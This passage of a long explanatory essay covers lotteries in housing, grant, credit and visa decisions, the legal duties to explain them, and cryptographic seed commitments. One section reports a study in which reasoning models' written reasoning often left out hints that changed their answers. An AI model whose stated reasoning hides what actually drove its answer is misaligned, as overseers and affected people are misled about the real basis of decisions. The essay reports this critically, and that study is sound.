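If the office now corrects the family's score from 0.65 to 0.665, its chance of selection rises from zero to about 4.8%, and the chance for each of the other 20 families in the draw falls by about a quarter of a percentage point. The smooth lottery also selects slightly needier families than the partial lottery, because it uses the scores inside the group and the partial lottery ignores them.

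The office still has to fill exactly 25 homes when the chances are unequal. Systematic sampling, an old method, needs only one random number. The office gives each family a segment of a line equal in length to its chance, so the whole line is 25 units long. It draws a starting point between 0 and 1, then moves along the line one unit at a time and gives a home to each family it lands on. It should shuffle the families first. If it lists them in order of score, the families scoring 0.75 and 0.76 sit next to each other with a combined length of exactly 1, so exactly one of them will win.

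Goldberg and colleagues prove a limit on how much the lottery can lower the winners' average score. With 25 homes, 100 families and a slope of 5, the average is at most 0.0375 below what a strict ranking would give, whatever the scores are. In the example, the loss is under 0.01. They also prove that no equally smooth rule could have a limit more than 25% lower in a case like this.

One weakness of the smooth rule is that it counts a gap of 0.01 the same anywhere on the scale, while MERIT uses only the order of the ranges. The office also has to choose the slope, and the mathematics doesn't determine which slope is fair. Smoothness can itself be a fault. If the office knew for certain that one family's need was slightly greater than another's, a strict ranking would put that family first, but a smooth lottery would give the two nearly equal chances. The smooth rule makes most sense where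 small gaps in the score are largely noise.

### What research funders have found

Most of the practical experience comes from research grants. Fang and Casadevall (2016), in *Research Funding*, proposed having reviewers identify the strongest proposals and then choosing among them by lottery, because reviewers cannot rank strong proposals accurately. The Health Research Council of New Zealand had already begun using a lottery in 2013, and the Swiss funder followed in 2019. The Volkswagen Foundation, the British Academy, the Austrian Science Fund and the Swedish research council Formas have also adopted partial lotteries.

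Funders vary in how much they leave to chance. Using the 2020 Swiss data, Goldberg and colleagues calculated that the Swiss procedure would send only 3.7% of 353 proposals, about 13, into the draw. This small share was partly deliberate. *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (2021) gives the controversy over lotteries as one reason to begin with ranges that should contain the true value only half of the time. Wider ranges would overlap the funding line more often and put more proposals into the draw. The British Academy draws among all proposals that pass a quality check, and about 60% pass.

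Reviewers' scores near the funding line are unreliable. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, cites an Australian analysis of 2,705 grant applications. It estimated that, with different reviewers, 59% of the 620 funded grants would sometimes have missed out, and only 9% of all applications would have won every time. Wang also cites an American health institute that temporarily had extra money and funded 165 grants below its usual line. They produced about as much cited research per dollar as the grants above it.

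But unreliable scores can still be useful. Wang studied 10,625 papers that a computer science conference had rejected and compared ways of choosing some to accept after all, judging the choices by later citations. Choosing the papers with the highest average scores beat a lottery at every number of extra places tested. Choosing those with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer did about as well as a lottery. The lottery included even the weakest rejected papers, whereas funders draw only among proposals that have passed a check. The study is therefore evidence against an equal lottery over everyone, but it provides little evidence about a draw among close cases. Citations are also an imperfect measure of quality, and Wang could trace them for only about 70% of the papers.

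The British Academy began its trial in 2022 with small grants for the humanities and social sciences. It reported in *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) that applications rose by about 70%, and that the share of awards going to researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 11% to 17%. The draw itself probably explains little of the rise in these researchers' share of awards, because their share of applications also rose, from 13% to 19%, leaving the gap between the two at two percentage points. The lottery may well have encouraged more of them to apply, but the figures only compare the years before and after it was introduced, and other things may have changed. The Academy extended the trial to 2028, partly because it did not yet have enough data on the research that the grants had paid for.

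A German foundation moved the lottery to the start of the selection process for its Freiraum programme, which funds new ideas in university teaching. Applicants submit an outline of 1,500 characters, and a draw decides who may write a full proposal. Luebber, Krach and colleagues (2025) report in *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* that the foundation received 5,792 eligible outlines in 2024, drew 500 of them, and funded 152 projects after review.

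Women received 38% of the awards in 2022 and about 47% in each of the next two years, after the lottery began. The comparison is weak, though. In 2022 the foundation accepted applications in the order they arrived, so the result doesn't show how a lottery compares with ordinary review. The researchers also used a statistical test that looks for change in only one direction. With a test that looks in both directions, the increase in awards to women would not have been statistically significant by the usual standard.

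The savings are more convincing because the lottery comes first, so 500 people write full proposals instead of several thousand. Luebber and colleagues estimate that this process used €4.2 million of people's time, against €13.1 million if everyone who was willing had written a full proposal. The estimate relies on applicants' own reports of their hours and of how sure they were that they would have applied without a lottery, but the process would save time even if the estimate were far off.

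The drawback is that the draw discards most ideas before anyone has judged them. This conflicts with the view that officials should turn to chance only after assessment stops being useful. *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (2018) suggests a compromise. When there are too few grants for all the good projects, applicants spend so much effort trying to stand out that it offsets much of the value of the funding. In the paper's model, removing weak projects and then drawing lots among the rest restores efficiency, although the average funded project is less valuable. This argument applies less to a housing office, because families do not write proposals and the office already has their records.

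### Randomising to balance errors between groups

Developers sometimes also add chance to a model to make its error rates equal across groups such as men and women. Suppose a bank wants to approve the same share of reliable borrowers, those who would repay, in two groups. In group A the model approves 80% of them. In group B, where scores are whole numbers, a cut-off of 7 approves 60% and a cut-off of 6 approves 90%, so no cut-off gives 80%. The bank can reach 80% by approving everyone in group B who scores 7 or more and a random two-thirds of those who score 6.

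Used like this, chance only decides between people with the same score. Using it is harder to defend when the bank wants to match two error rates at once. Suppose the model approves 80% of the reliable borrowers in group A and 60% of those in group B, and wrongly approves 20% of the people who would default in each group. The bank can equalize these rates by keeping a random 73% of its approvals in group A and approving a random 7% of its refusals there. Both groups then have rates of 60% and 20%, but nobody in group B is better off, and more than a quarter of the people the model approved in group A are now refused.

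The objection is that these people lose out for the sake of a statistic. They are not competing for a scarce good, so the arguments for lotteries between competing claims don't apply. One of them could fairly ask what she did that an approved applicant with the same record did not. The bank can reply that everyone in her group with her result had the same chance, but that is little comfort when the loan was available. Balancing errors matters, because a model that misses reliable borrowers in one group harms them. Better data on group B would address that harm directly. Research on randomised classifiers, including work by Agarwal and Deshpande cited by Jain and colleagues, aims to reduce the accuracy lost in meeting a fairness target, but greater overall accuracy doesn't resolve the complaint of an applicant who lost the draw.

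### Accepting some people at random in order to learn

A lender can find out whether people repay only by lending to them. If its model wrongly scores a certain kind of borrower as risky, the lender refuses all such borrowers and never collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. Research funders have the same problem. As Wang notes, reviewers score every proposal, but funders can usually see results only for the projects they funded, so a study of those projects cannot properly test whether the scores were right.

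One solution is for the lender to accept at random a few applicants it would otherwise refuse. Suppose a model predicts that 30% of the people below the cut-off would repay. The lender approves 200 of them by lot and 120 repay, a rate of 60%, give or take about 7 points. That is strong evidence that the model is wrong about this group. The choice has to be random because loan officers would pick the most promising applicants, and the lender would then learn little about the rest.

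Experiments like this cost money. If the model had been right, about 140 of the 200 loans would have gone bad. Defaults also hurt borrowers, who can be left with debts and a damaged credit record. The objection is that the lender is experimenting on people, some of whom it expects to default, to improve its own business. This objection is weaker if the lender tells applicants about the scheme, keeps the loans small and concentrates on people close to the cut-off, but the lender has the least to learn about those people.

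When homes are scarce, a housing office that gives one at random to a low-scoring family to test its model leaves a needier family without one. Future families may benefit from a better model, but on Broome's account a benefit to others gives the low-scoring family no claim to the home. Jain and colleagues draw a similar distinction when they note that research on randomising to learn mostly concerns a single decision-maker's own benefit, whereas their lotteries are meant to respect people's claims.

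When a model predicts need, evidence can also be missing about the people who were helped. In the test on Swiss records, Jain and colleagues wanted to predict who would stay unemployed without help, and the records could show this only for people who had not received any. An agency that always helps the neediest has no record of what would have happened to them without help. A partial lottery supplies some of this evidence as a by-product, because some of the people it leaves without help have scores close to the winners'. By comparing the two groups later, the agency can check its predictions and see whether the help worked. The comparison doesn't cover people outside the draw, however, so mistakes about those with very low scores stay hidden.

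## Legal duties to give reasons for a decision made partly by chance

A family that loses a partial lottery usually learns the result from a letter, and the law often specifies its contents. None of the main duties to give reasons mentions lotteries. Legislators wrote them mostly for cases where somebody rejects a person after assessing the facts about them, so it is unclear whether "your name was not drawn" counts as a reason. It usually can, if the decision-maker also explains the steps that led to the draw. An unstable model is a harder case, because nobody can truthfully explain the steps that led to its output.

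### The principal reasons for refusing credit

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people to know why a lender refused them credit. Regulation B, which implements the Act, generally gives the lender 30 days from receiving a complete application to send the applicant the reasons or an offer to supply them on request. The lender must give the specific, principal reasons, and cannot simply cite its internal policies or report that the applicant's score was too low.

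Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender that uses a points system may find the principal reasons for refusing credit by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who scored at or just above the pass mark. Suppose an applicant got 20 points for credit history where those people averaged 45, 40 for income where they averaged 55, and 30 for existing debts where they averaged 33. The gaps are 25, 15 and 3, so the lender would cite her credit history and then her income. The lender must give the actual reason even if the applicant can't see what that factor has to do with repaying a loan.

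This is harder with a complex model that has no fixed points for each factor. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, said in a circular that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if it leaves them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. It added in a 2023 circular that a lender can't just tick the closest item on the Bureau's sample form. Circulars are guidance without the force of law, and the Bureau can withdraw them far more easily than a regulation. In May 2025 it withdrew 67 guidance documents in a single notice. Applicants are therefore safer relying on the Act, the regulation and the commentary, which already require lenders to describe accurately the factors they considered.

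A lender that draws lots can meet this duty. If it has money for 25 loans and 40 applicants who meet its standards equally well, the accurate reason for refusing 15 of them is that the money ran out and a draw decided who would get it. It would be inaccurate to cite a weakness found by searching a refused applicant's file, such as an old debt. If a lender instead approves a few applicants at random from below its cut-off, to learn from the results, the people it still refuses are below the cut-off because of their income or credit history. The notice should give those as the principal reasons, rather than the draw.

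Credit law is much less useful when chance influenced the choice of model. A lender can accurately report which factors lowered an applicant's score under the model it uses, but she would not learn from the notice that an equally accurate model would have approved her.

### The bar on arbitrary agency action

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 allows courts to set aside a federal agency's action if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The Supreme Court explained the test in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), after an agency had scrapped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts. An agency must examine the relevant data and show a rational connection between the facts it found and the choice it made. Under *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), courts judge the action on the grounds the agency relied on at the time, so its lawyers cannot supply new ones later.

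According to *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026), the Court later withdrew deference to agencies' interpretations of the law in 2024, and on 29 June 2026 it ended Congress's ability to shield expert agencies from removal by the president. These rulings affect who interprets statutes and who controls agencies, but agencies must still explain their decisions.

Caputo reports that federal agencies listed more than 3,600 uses of AI, several hundred of them "high-impact". He proposes that an agency keep a dossier on each system, covering its purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions, as part of the record that courts review. If a decision included a random draw, the dossier would also have to contain the probabilities used and the random seed, because the model's version alone would not show how the agency reached the result.

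In this area of law, "arbitrary" means lacking an adequate reason, which is close to the sense used earlier, so an agency can choose at random without acting arbitrarily. Adrian Vermeule, a scholar of administrative law, makes the fullest argument for this in *Rationally Arbitrary Decisions in Administrative Law* (2015). He distinguishes reasons for choosing a particular option from reasons for choosing any option at all. Suppose an agency must set a safety limit, and the evidence rules out very high and very low numbers but gives no reason to prefer 10 to 12 or 12 to 10. The agency still has an excellent reason to pick one of them, because having no limit would be worse than either. Vermeule calls such a choice rationally arbitrary and argues that courts should accept it, even if the agency tossed a coin.

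Agencies could plead uncertainty to avoid work. Vermeule would have courts check that an agency has put enough effort into gathering information. But he adds that sometimes nobody can know whether more research would be worthwhile, and that courts should then defer to the agency on that question too. This weakens the safeguard, because it is hard to contradict an agency that says it couldn't tell whether further study would help. The housing office is easier to check because it can retrain its model, or have two officials score the same families separately, and measure how often the families' order changes.

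### Lots among equally qualified applicants

The Constitution's guarantee of due process binds a city housing office, although the Administrative Procedure Act does not. A federal appeals court applied that guarantee to public housing in *Holmes v. New York City Housing Authority* (1968). The authority received about 90,000 applications a year and could house about 10,000 families. Applicants complained that it did not process applications in order or under any standard they could discover, that it never considered some of them, and that applications lapsed after two years.

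The court refused to dismiss the case. It held that due process requires a housing authority to select tenants by "ascertainable standards", because uncontrolled discretion over such a large programme would invite abuse. When many applicants are equally qualified under those standards, the authority must choose among them in some reasonable way, such as "by lot or on the basis of the chronological order of application". The court took that phrase from *Hornsby v. Allen*, a 1964 case about liquor licences in Atlanta.

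Under *Holmes*, an authority may use a lottery only after applying standards. The ruling's constitutional basis has become less secure since *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), in which the Supreme Court held that due process protects a benefit only if a person has a legitimate claim of entitlement to it. Someone who has merely applied for a home may not have such a claim.

However, the practice no longer depends on the constitutional argument. Federal public housing regulations require authorities to choose between applicants of equal priority by date and time of application or by a drawing or other random method, and the method must leave a clear audit trail. A partial lottery fits this rule if the office places the 20 families with scores from 0.66 to 0.85 in one priority group. The smooth lottery fits less well because it gives those families different chances, which seems to treat their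 priority as unequal.

The US government has moved from equal to unequal chances in allocating H-1B visas, which employers use to hire foreign specialists. The law generally limits new visas to 65,000 a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced American degrees. Demand is much higher, so the immigration service held a lottery. Some employers argued that this broke a statute requiring the service to issue visas in the order in which petitions are filed, but a federal court in Oregon upheld the lottery in *Walker Macy v. USCIS* (2017).

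In January 2021 the Department of Homeland Security adopted a strict ranking by wage level. A court struck it down that September because the acting secretary who issued it did not lawfully hold the office. The department then chose a weighted lottery. It published the final rule on 29 December 2025 and applied it from the March 2026 registration season. The four official wage levels are based on how a job's pay compares with pay for the same occupation in the same area. Workers at the highest level get four entries in the draw, and those at the lower levels get three, two and one.

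The department estimated that an equal lottery would give every worker a chance of about 30%, and that the weighted one would give chances of about 15%, 31%, 46% and 61% from the lowest level to the highest. These figures rise in proportion to the number of entries, but a worker who wins on one entry gains nothing from the others, so the real chances would be somewhat closer together.

The department explained that its weights favour higher-paid and more skilled workers, while its use of chance leaves employers at every wage level some opportunity to hire. This explanation makes the rule much easier to defend than unexplained odds, but people can still dispute the weights. A well-paid person in a modestly paid occupation gets four entries, while a beginner in a highly paid occupation gets one, even if the beginner earns more. Courts also no longer have to accept an agency's reading of a statute,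 so the department would need to persuade a judge that the law allows wages to affect the odds.

### Judges who toss coins

Judges have been disciplined for deciding cases by chance. In 1982 Alan Friess, a criminal court judge in New York, tossed a coin to decide whether a pickpocket would serve 20 or 30 days in jail. The state's judicial conduct commission ruled against him, and he was permanently out of the judiciary by the following year. In 2007 the Supreme Court of Virginia removed James Michael Shull, a judge who had tossed a coin to decide which parent would have a child at Christmas. He was also removed for making a woman lower her trousers in court to show an injury, but the court condemned the toss in its own right because it suggested that judges decide serious matters by games of chance instead of on the evidence and the law.

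Virginia law allows chance to settle some decisions. In January 2018 officials decided a tied election for the state's House of Delegates by drawing a name from a bowl. The votes gave them no further basis for choosing a winner, and state law already provided for drawing lots in a tie. Shull, by contrast, tossed a coin when he still had the parents' evidence to weigh, and no rule had told the parents to expect a decision by chance.

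A judge also has less need of a lottery than a housing office does. Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, point out that judges must deliver a judgment even when the law is unclear, and that rules on the burden of proof settle cases with insufficient evidence. For example, a creditor who cannot prove a debt loses the case. The law already supplies a reason for that result, and a coin toss would replace it. Linna and Linna add that each step of a legal decision must be justifiable, so that the parties, higher courts and the public can examine it.

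Deciding by coin toss where a child spends Christmas is a harder case than deciding a jail sentence that way, because two good parents may have equally strong claims. In a separate essay, *Solomonic Judgements*, Elster considered tossing a coin in custody disputes, partly because a long fight over which parent is slightly better can itself hurt the child. His argument has some force, but it supports a published rule for evenly matched parents, not a judge's decision on the day to toss a coin. Judges can also let the parents alternate Christmases.

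### Explaining automated decisions in the European Union

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people in the EU a right to meaningful information about the logic of decisions covered by Article 22, which are those made solely by automated means and with legal or similarly significant effects. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself such a decision if the company that receives the score relies on it heavily. Companies therefore can't avoid the rule simply by having one produce the score and another act on it.

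The court defined the required explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the credit agency had actually applied to their personal data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand. A complex formula, or a detailed description of every step in the calculation, is not enough. It may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. If the agency claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the agency's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

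A designed lottery can readily meet these requirements. The office can explain how it scored a family's file, how the score set the family's chance, and how the draw determined the result. It can also describe how different data would have affected that chance, as long as it makes clear that a higher score might not have changed the outcome. The ruling also implies that the office can't just send the family its program and the random seed. An expert could use them to reproduce the result, but most families would learn nothing from them.

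Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* gives a person affected by certain decisions a separate right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions based on the output of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, except those used for critical infrastructure. The list includes systems that assess creditworthiness and systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits and services. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 does not require the decision to be fully automated, so it can also apply where an official makes the final choice.

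A simple random number generator is probably not an AI system under the Act, because the Act defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer how to produce outputs. For the housing office, the AI system is the model that scores families. But the random draw is one of the "main elements" of a decision to refuse a family, so an explanation that covers only the score would be incomplete.

Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the general date for applying the AI Act, but its start date is not entirely clear. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, kept the general date but postponed three sections of the rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III. Article 86 is in another chapter, and the amendment did not change it.

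One of the postponed sections, however, contains the rule that classifies the systems in Annex III as high-risk. A family could argue that it already has the right, because Article 86 refers directly to the list. An office could reply that no system on the list is legally high-risk until December 2027. The amending regulation does not settle the question. Systems already in use before the high-risk rules apply are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, although public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030 (Future of Privacy Forum, *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline*, 2026). A family refused by an older system may therefore have to wait several years for this right, and until then the GDPR is the safer basis for a request.

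### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado passed the first broad American state law on high-risk AI in 2024 but repealed it before it took effect. Byte Back (2026) reports that the governor signed the repeal on 14 May 2026; the law was due to start on 30 June. Its replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies from 1 January 2027. It covers decisions about housing, jobs, credit, insurance, education, health care and essential public services if an automated system had more than a trivial influence on the result.

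Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) notes that the law's start date depends on the state attorney general completing the necessary rules in time, and that the federal government has set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. A lawsuit by the AI company xAI could also delay the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The attorney general's office filed draft rules on 11 August 2026 and took comments until 26 October.

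Under the statute, an organisation has 30 days after an unfavourable decision to describe the decision and the system's role in plain language. The duty to give principal reasons comes from the draft rules, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), which resemble federal credit law but cover many more kinds of decision. An organisation may not cite only its internal standards as its reasons. If it relied on a score, it must disclose the score and the personal data behind it. If a single fact led to automatic refusal, it must identify that fact.

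The most important provision for unstable models is that an organisation breaks the law if it can't accurately explain the principal reasons its system contributed to a refusal. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026) concludes that employers could not use a tool whose supplier can't produce such reasons.

None of the draft's sector examples includes a draw. In one, an employer's system picks 10 of 87 applicants for interview, and the employer must notify the other 77. If the system had drawn lots between equally good applicants for the last few places, the draw would be a principal reason for rejecting those who lost, and their notices would have to mention it. The draw itself might also count as automated decision-making, because Colorado's definition, unlike the EU's definition of AI, covers any technology that computes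 an output from personal data and helps to make a decision about someone. That could include a program that picks names from a list of applicants.

The Colorado law clearly covers private landlords and lenders. It may not cover a city housing office, because its duties fall on a "person doing business in Colorado", although it lists public benefits among the decisions it covers. California's privacy regulations take a similar approach. By 1 January 2027, businesses that use automated systems for significant decisions must comply with duties that include explaining the system's logic to people who ask.

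### A statement of reasons in four layers

An office can meet most of these duties by explaining separately why the family was eligible, why it had a particular chance of being selected, why the office drew lots, and what the result of the draw was. Each explanation addresses a different complaint, so the family can see which part it wants to dispute.

Suppose the housing office uses the partial lottery, and a family with a score of 0.76 loses the draw. The office could write:

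> We are sorry that we cannot offer your family a home this time. You met all the conditions, but so did 99 other families, and we had 25 homes. A computer model scored each family's need from 0 to 1. Your score was 0.76, based mainly on your 41 nights without shelter last year, your income and your two children. Families with scores of 0.86 or more received homes without a draw. You were one of 20 families with scores from 0.66 to 0.85, who entered a draw for the last 10 homes, each with a 50% chance. We used a draw because we cannot reliably tell from the scores which of these 20 families has the greatest need. When we rebuilt the model using different past records, many of them changed places in the ranking. We published this rule on 2 March, before we scored any family. If we had given homes to the families with the 25 highest scores, you would have received the last one. On 16 March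 a computer put the 20 families in random order, and the first ten received homes. You came 13th. No member of staff changed the scores or the order. The enclosed sheet explains how to correct your file, ask for a review and check the draw.

The sentence about the last home is the most painful. An office might prefer to leave it out, but the family could learn the same fact from a published list of scores, and the omission would then look like concealment. Including it also forces the office to justify the draw. The family lost a home that a ranking would have given it, so the office needs real evidence that the ranking was unreliable. If the office never rebuilt the model, or rebuilt it and found that the order hardly changed, the paragraph about the draw is false and the family has a strong complaint.

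With the smooth lottery, the letter would give the family's chance as 52.5% and explain why families with slightly higher scores had better odds. A letter for the partial lottery would be shorter and easier to follow, but the office would have to be able to justify giving the family at 0.66 the same chance as the family at 0.85.

The office does not have to write every layer from scratch for each family. The H-1B programme sets out its weights and the reasons for them in a published rule, and each employer learns only whether the service selected its worker. Where a full explanation of each decision is not feasible, Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, similarly recommends that organisations publish stable principles for the whole system and send short, plain letters about decisions with serious consequences. But if the office publishes only the general reasons, each family has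 to work out its own score and chance, the information it most needs to spot a mistake.

The office can't explain in its letter why this family came 13th and another came 8th, except by pointing to the random order. Legally, that should be enough. In *Holmes*, the court accepted lots between equally qualified applicants without requiring a further reason for each result, and credit law requires lenders to give the actual reason for a refusal, which here includes the draw. A family may still find this unsatisfying, but the office would have to invent any further reason, since it used the draw because it had no good reason to prefer one of these families to another.

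### When nobody announced the chances

Suppose the office gives the same files to an unstable language model and treats its list as a strict ranking. The family is 25th in one run and 31st in the run the office happens to use. The office can still complete the first layer of the letter, but not the others.

| Layer | Partial lottery | Unstable language model |
|---|---|---|
| Why the family was eligible | It met the published conditions | It met the published conditions |
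| Why it had that chance | Its score put it in a group of 20 with 10 homes to share | Nobody set a chance, and the office did not know there was one |
| Why the office used lots | It had evidence that the model could not separate these families | It did not mean to use lots |
| How the draw fell | A recorded order put the family 13th | There was no separate draw, and the result may have depended on random word choices and on other requests to the server |

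The office could try to fill the gaps afterwards by running the model again. If the family got a home in 430 of 1,000 new runs, its chance was probably between 40% and 46%. This is useful evidence that the model's decisions are unstable, but it does not justify giving the family that chance. Another family in equal need might have got a home in 610 runs, and the office could give no reason for the difference. The estimate may also be wrong for the original decision if the supplier has since updated the model.

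The office also cannot explain the decision by citing facts about the family. For example, it might write that the family had spent fewer nights without shelter than others on the list, but that was equally true in the runs where the family got a home. A fact that would be true whichever way the decision went cannot explain the outcome. At most, it helps to explain why the family's chance of a home was 43% and not 90%.

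The office would therefore struggle to meet each of the main duties. It couldn't show a rational connection between the family's circumstances and the difference between the two runs, or describe the principles it had "actually applied" when those principles produced two different lists. Under Colorado's draft rules, an organisation in this position might list the factors that usually affect the model's output as the principal reasons, but a strict regulator would probably reject them if the same factors had led to acceptance an hour earlier.

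The office could repair the procedure before using it by announcing that it will run the model 100 times and give each family a chance of a home equal to the share of runs in which it ranks among the top 25. Each run puts exactly 25 families in that group, so the shares add up to 25, the number of homes. The office would then allocate the homes in a single random draw with a recorded seed. Every family would have a known chance, and the office could explain how it arose.

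The office would still need to explain the third layer, why chance should decide. To do so, it would need to show that the model's output varies mainly for families whose needs really are close. If the output varies because of how a caseworker phrased a note, the lottery's odds are precise but depend on something irrelevant. Abiri's published principles wouldn't solve this either, since a family can hardly recognise a stable principle behind results that vary with the wording of its file.

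### Reasons written after the decision

If an official asks a language model why it ranked the family 31st, it will probably produce a fluent explanation within seconds, citing income, children and nights without shelter. The explanation may describe the family accurately and still be wrong about what caused the ranking. The model writes it by predicting suitable text from the file and the result, and it would have justified 25th place in much the same way if the other run had been used.

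A model can write explanations to fit a list it has already produced. *Can LLMs Rank?* includes a similar method, which shuffles the families and then reports comparisons that match the shuffled order. Such explanations may never contradict the list, so an official who checks them against it could find no errors even if the list is arbitrary.

Asking the model to reason before it answers is better, because it then produces the answer from text that includes the reasoning. But the written reasoning can still omit something that influenced the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by adding hints about the answer to a set of questions. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39% of the time. Newer models may disclose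 more, but the result shows why an office cannot assume that the written reasoning includes everything that led to the answer.

Decision models return a probability and no text, so any reasons in the decision letter must come from somewhere else, such as a second model that sees the file and the result. The second model has no record of what determined the first model's probability, so the reasons it gives can only be guesses.

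An office can test whether a stated reason affects the result. If the stated reason for refusing a family a home is its small number of children, the office can change two children to four in a copy of the file and run the original system many times on both versions. Suppose the family gets a home in 43% of 1,000 runs with two children and 44% of 1,000 with four. Chance could explain that gap, so the office has no evidence that the number of children mattered and should not cite it. If the rate with four children is 70%, the number of children did affect the family's chance of getting a home, but the test does not show what determined the result of the single run used for the decision.

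People also invent reasons for decisions they have already made, and courts offer some protection against this. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the government's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census, because emails and testimony showed that officials had decided first and looked for a justification later. An office that generates its reasons with a language model may have no comparable evidence unless it keeps the model's inputs and outputs from the run that decided the case.

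## Fixing and checking the random seed

A family told that it came 13th has to trust that the office's computer produced only one order. A clerk could have run the program five times and kept the list he liked best, and all five lists would look equally random. People who want to rule this out often suggest fixing the random seed, the value from which the computer derives its random numbers. But they use "fixing the seed" for three different practices, and only one of them rules out choosing among several runs.

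An office with a constant seed uses the same number, such as 42, for every case. With a recorded seed, the office lets the computer pick a new number for each draw and saves it in the file. With a committed seed, the office publicly binds itself to a number, or to a way of obtaining one, before it knows whom the draw will affect. All three practices help the office replay a draw.

| | Constant seed | Recorded seed | Committed seed |
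|---|---|---|---|
| Can the office pick a seed that favours someone? | Only when it first adopts the seed | Yes, by running the draw again and saving the last seed | No, if it commits before it knows the applicants |
| Can an applicant work out the result in advance? | Yes, once the seed becomes known | No | No, unless someone leaks the seed |
| Does a person's luck change from one draw to the next? | Often not | Yes | Yes |

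### Why any result looks valid

When a decision depends on chance, any possible result is consistent with the rules, however unlikely it is. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a coin that lands heads 99 times out of 100. If an official reports tails, nobody can show that he cheated, because tails sometimes comes up.

The person running the program could have rerun it until it gave the result he wanted, or made many random choices first and then decided which one went with which case. A machine that tumbles numbered balls allows only a few attempts an hour, but a computer can make thousands or millions in minutes.

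In the partial lottery, where 20 families compete for 10 homes, a clerk could rerun the draw until it gave the wanted result with very little effort. Getting a home for one particular friend would take two runs on average, and getting homes for all five of five friends would take about 62. There are 184,756 ways to choose 10 families from 20, so even a clerk who wanted one exact set of winners could probably get it within a morning.

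Publishing the program would not expose him. As Kroll explains in a blog post for the London School of Economics, lottery software often takes its randomness from its surroundings, such as the time of day, disk activity or mouse movements. A reviewer cannot recreate those conditions, so she can confirm that the code chooses at random but not that it chose these winners.

Saving the seed solves that problem, because a reviewer can use it to regenerate every later number and check the list. But the clerk may have done several runs and saved the seed only from the one they kept. Kroll and colleagues also point out that log files are ordinary files, which someone can rewrite afterwards. An office can send copies of its logs to a separate system, but the family then has to trust whoever runs that system.

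A clerk who can't change the seed may still benefit from knowing it. If the program assigns random numbers in sequence, he can calculate that the fourth case will get a favorable number and put a friend fourth. Kroll and colleagues call this shopping for random values, and suggest that the office commit to the order of the cases before anyone chooses the seed.

### Committing to the rule and the seed

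Kroll and colleagues list four things that computer science can help an office to guarantee, which together make up procedural regularity:

1. The office used the same rule for every decision.
2. It settled the whole rule, and reliably recorded it, before it knew the particular people.
3. Anyone with the rule and the inputs can reproduce each decision.
4. No interested party controls any of the random inputs.

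A saved seed helps only with the third requirement. To meet the others, an office can use a cryptographic commitment. The office computes a short code from a file and a secret key, then publishes the code, which nobody can use to work out the contents of the file. When the office later releases the file and key, anyone can check that the file is the same, because finding a different file and key that fit the code is not feasible. The file can contain a seed, the program or the families' data. If the office publishes the code for its program on 2 March and alters the program before the draw on 16 March, the altered program will not match the code.

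A commitment doesn't force the office to reveal what it committed to. The office may have destroyed the key or committed to nonsense. Outsiders would know that it had misbehaved but not how, so Kroll and colleagues suggest that an oversight body could punish the office and assume the worst about the missing file.

One proposal is to build the seed from values that no single party controls. In the simplest version, each applicant writes a short random number on the form, and the office combines it with a secret number that it committed to long before and an identifier that is difficult to change, such as a social security number. The applicant's number prevents the office from choosing a secret that makes a known person win. The secret prevents applicants from trying out numbers at home until they find a winning one. The identifier gives different seeds to two applicants who both write 1234.

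An official who knows the secret could still tell a friend which number to write. Kroll and colleagues recommend a fuller version that adds a random value from a trusted outside party. This prevents such tips from working if the outside party publishes the value after applications close.

Families' records are private, so the office cannot publish everything for strangers to check. Kroll and colleagues propose using zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the facts behind it. The office would publish separate commitments to its rule, a family's data and the decision, and a proof that applying the rule to the data gives that decision. If the family disputed the case, a court could order the office to open the commitments. Most families could not check such a proof themselves and would depend on experts. Kroll and colleagues also acknowledge that their methods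 can be inefficient for some uses.

### The 2012 visa lottery

A lottery can also fail without anyone cheating. The US diversity visa programme was meant to give 50,000 visas a year to people from countries that had sent few immigrants, and the law required the government to issue them "strictly in a random order". The State Department received almost 15 million petitions for the 2012 round. Its regulations required a computer to number the petitions in each region, put them in random order and take the winners from the top.

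The department posted the results on 1 May 2011. Four days later it blocked access to them after people complained that almost all the winners had applied on the first two days of the entry period. By then about 22,000 winners had seen their results.

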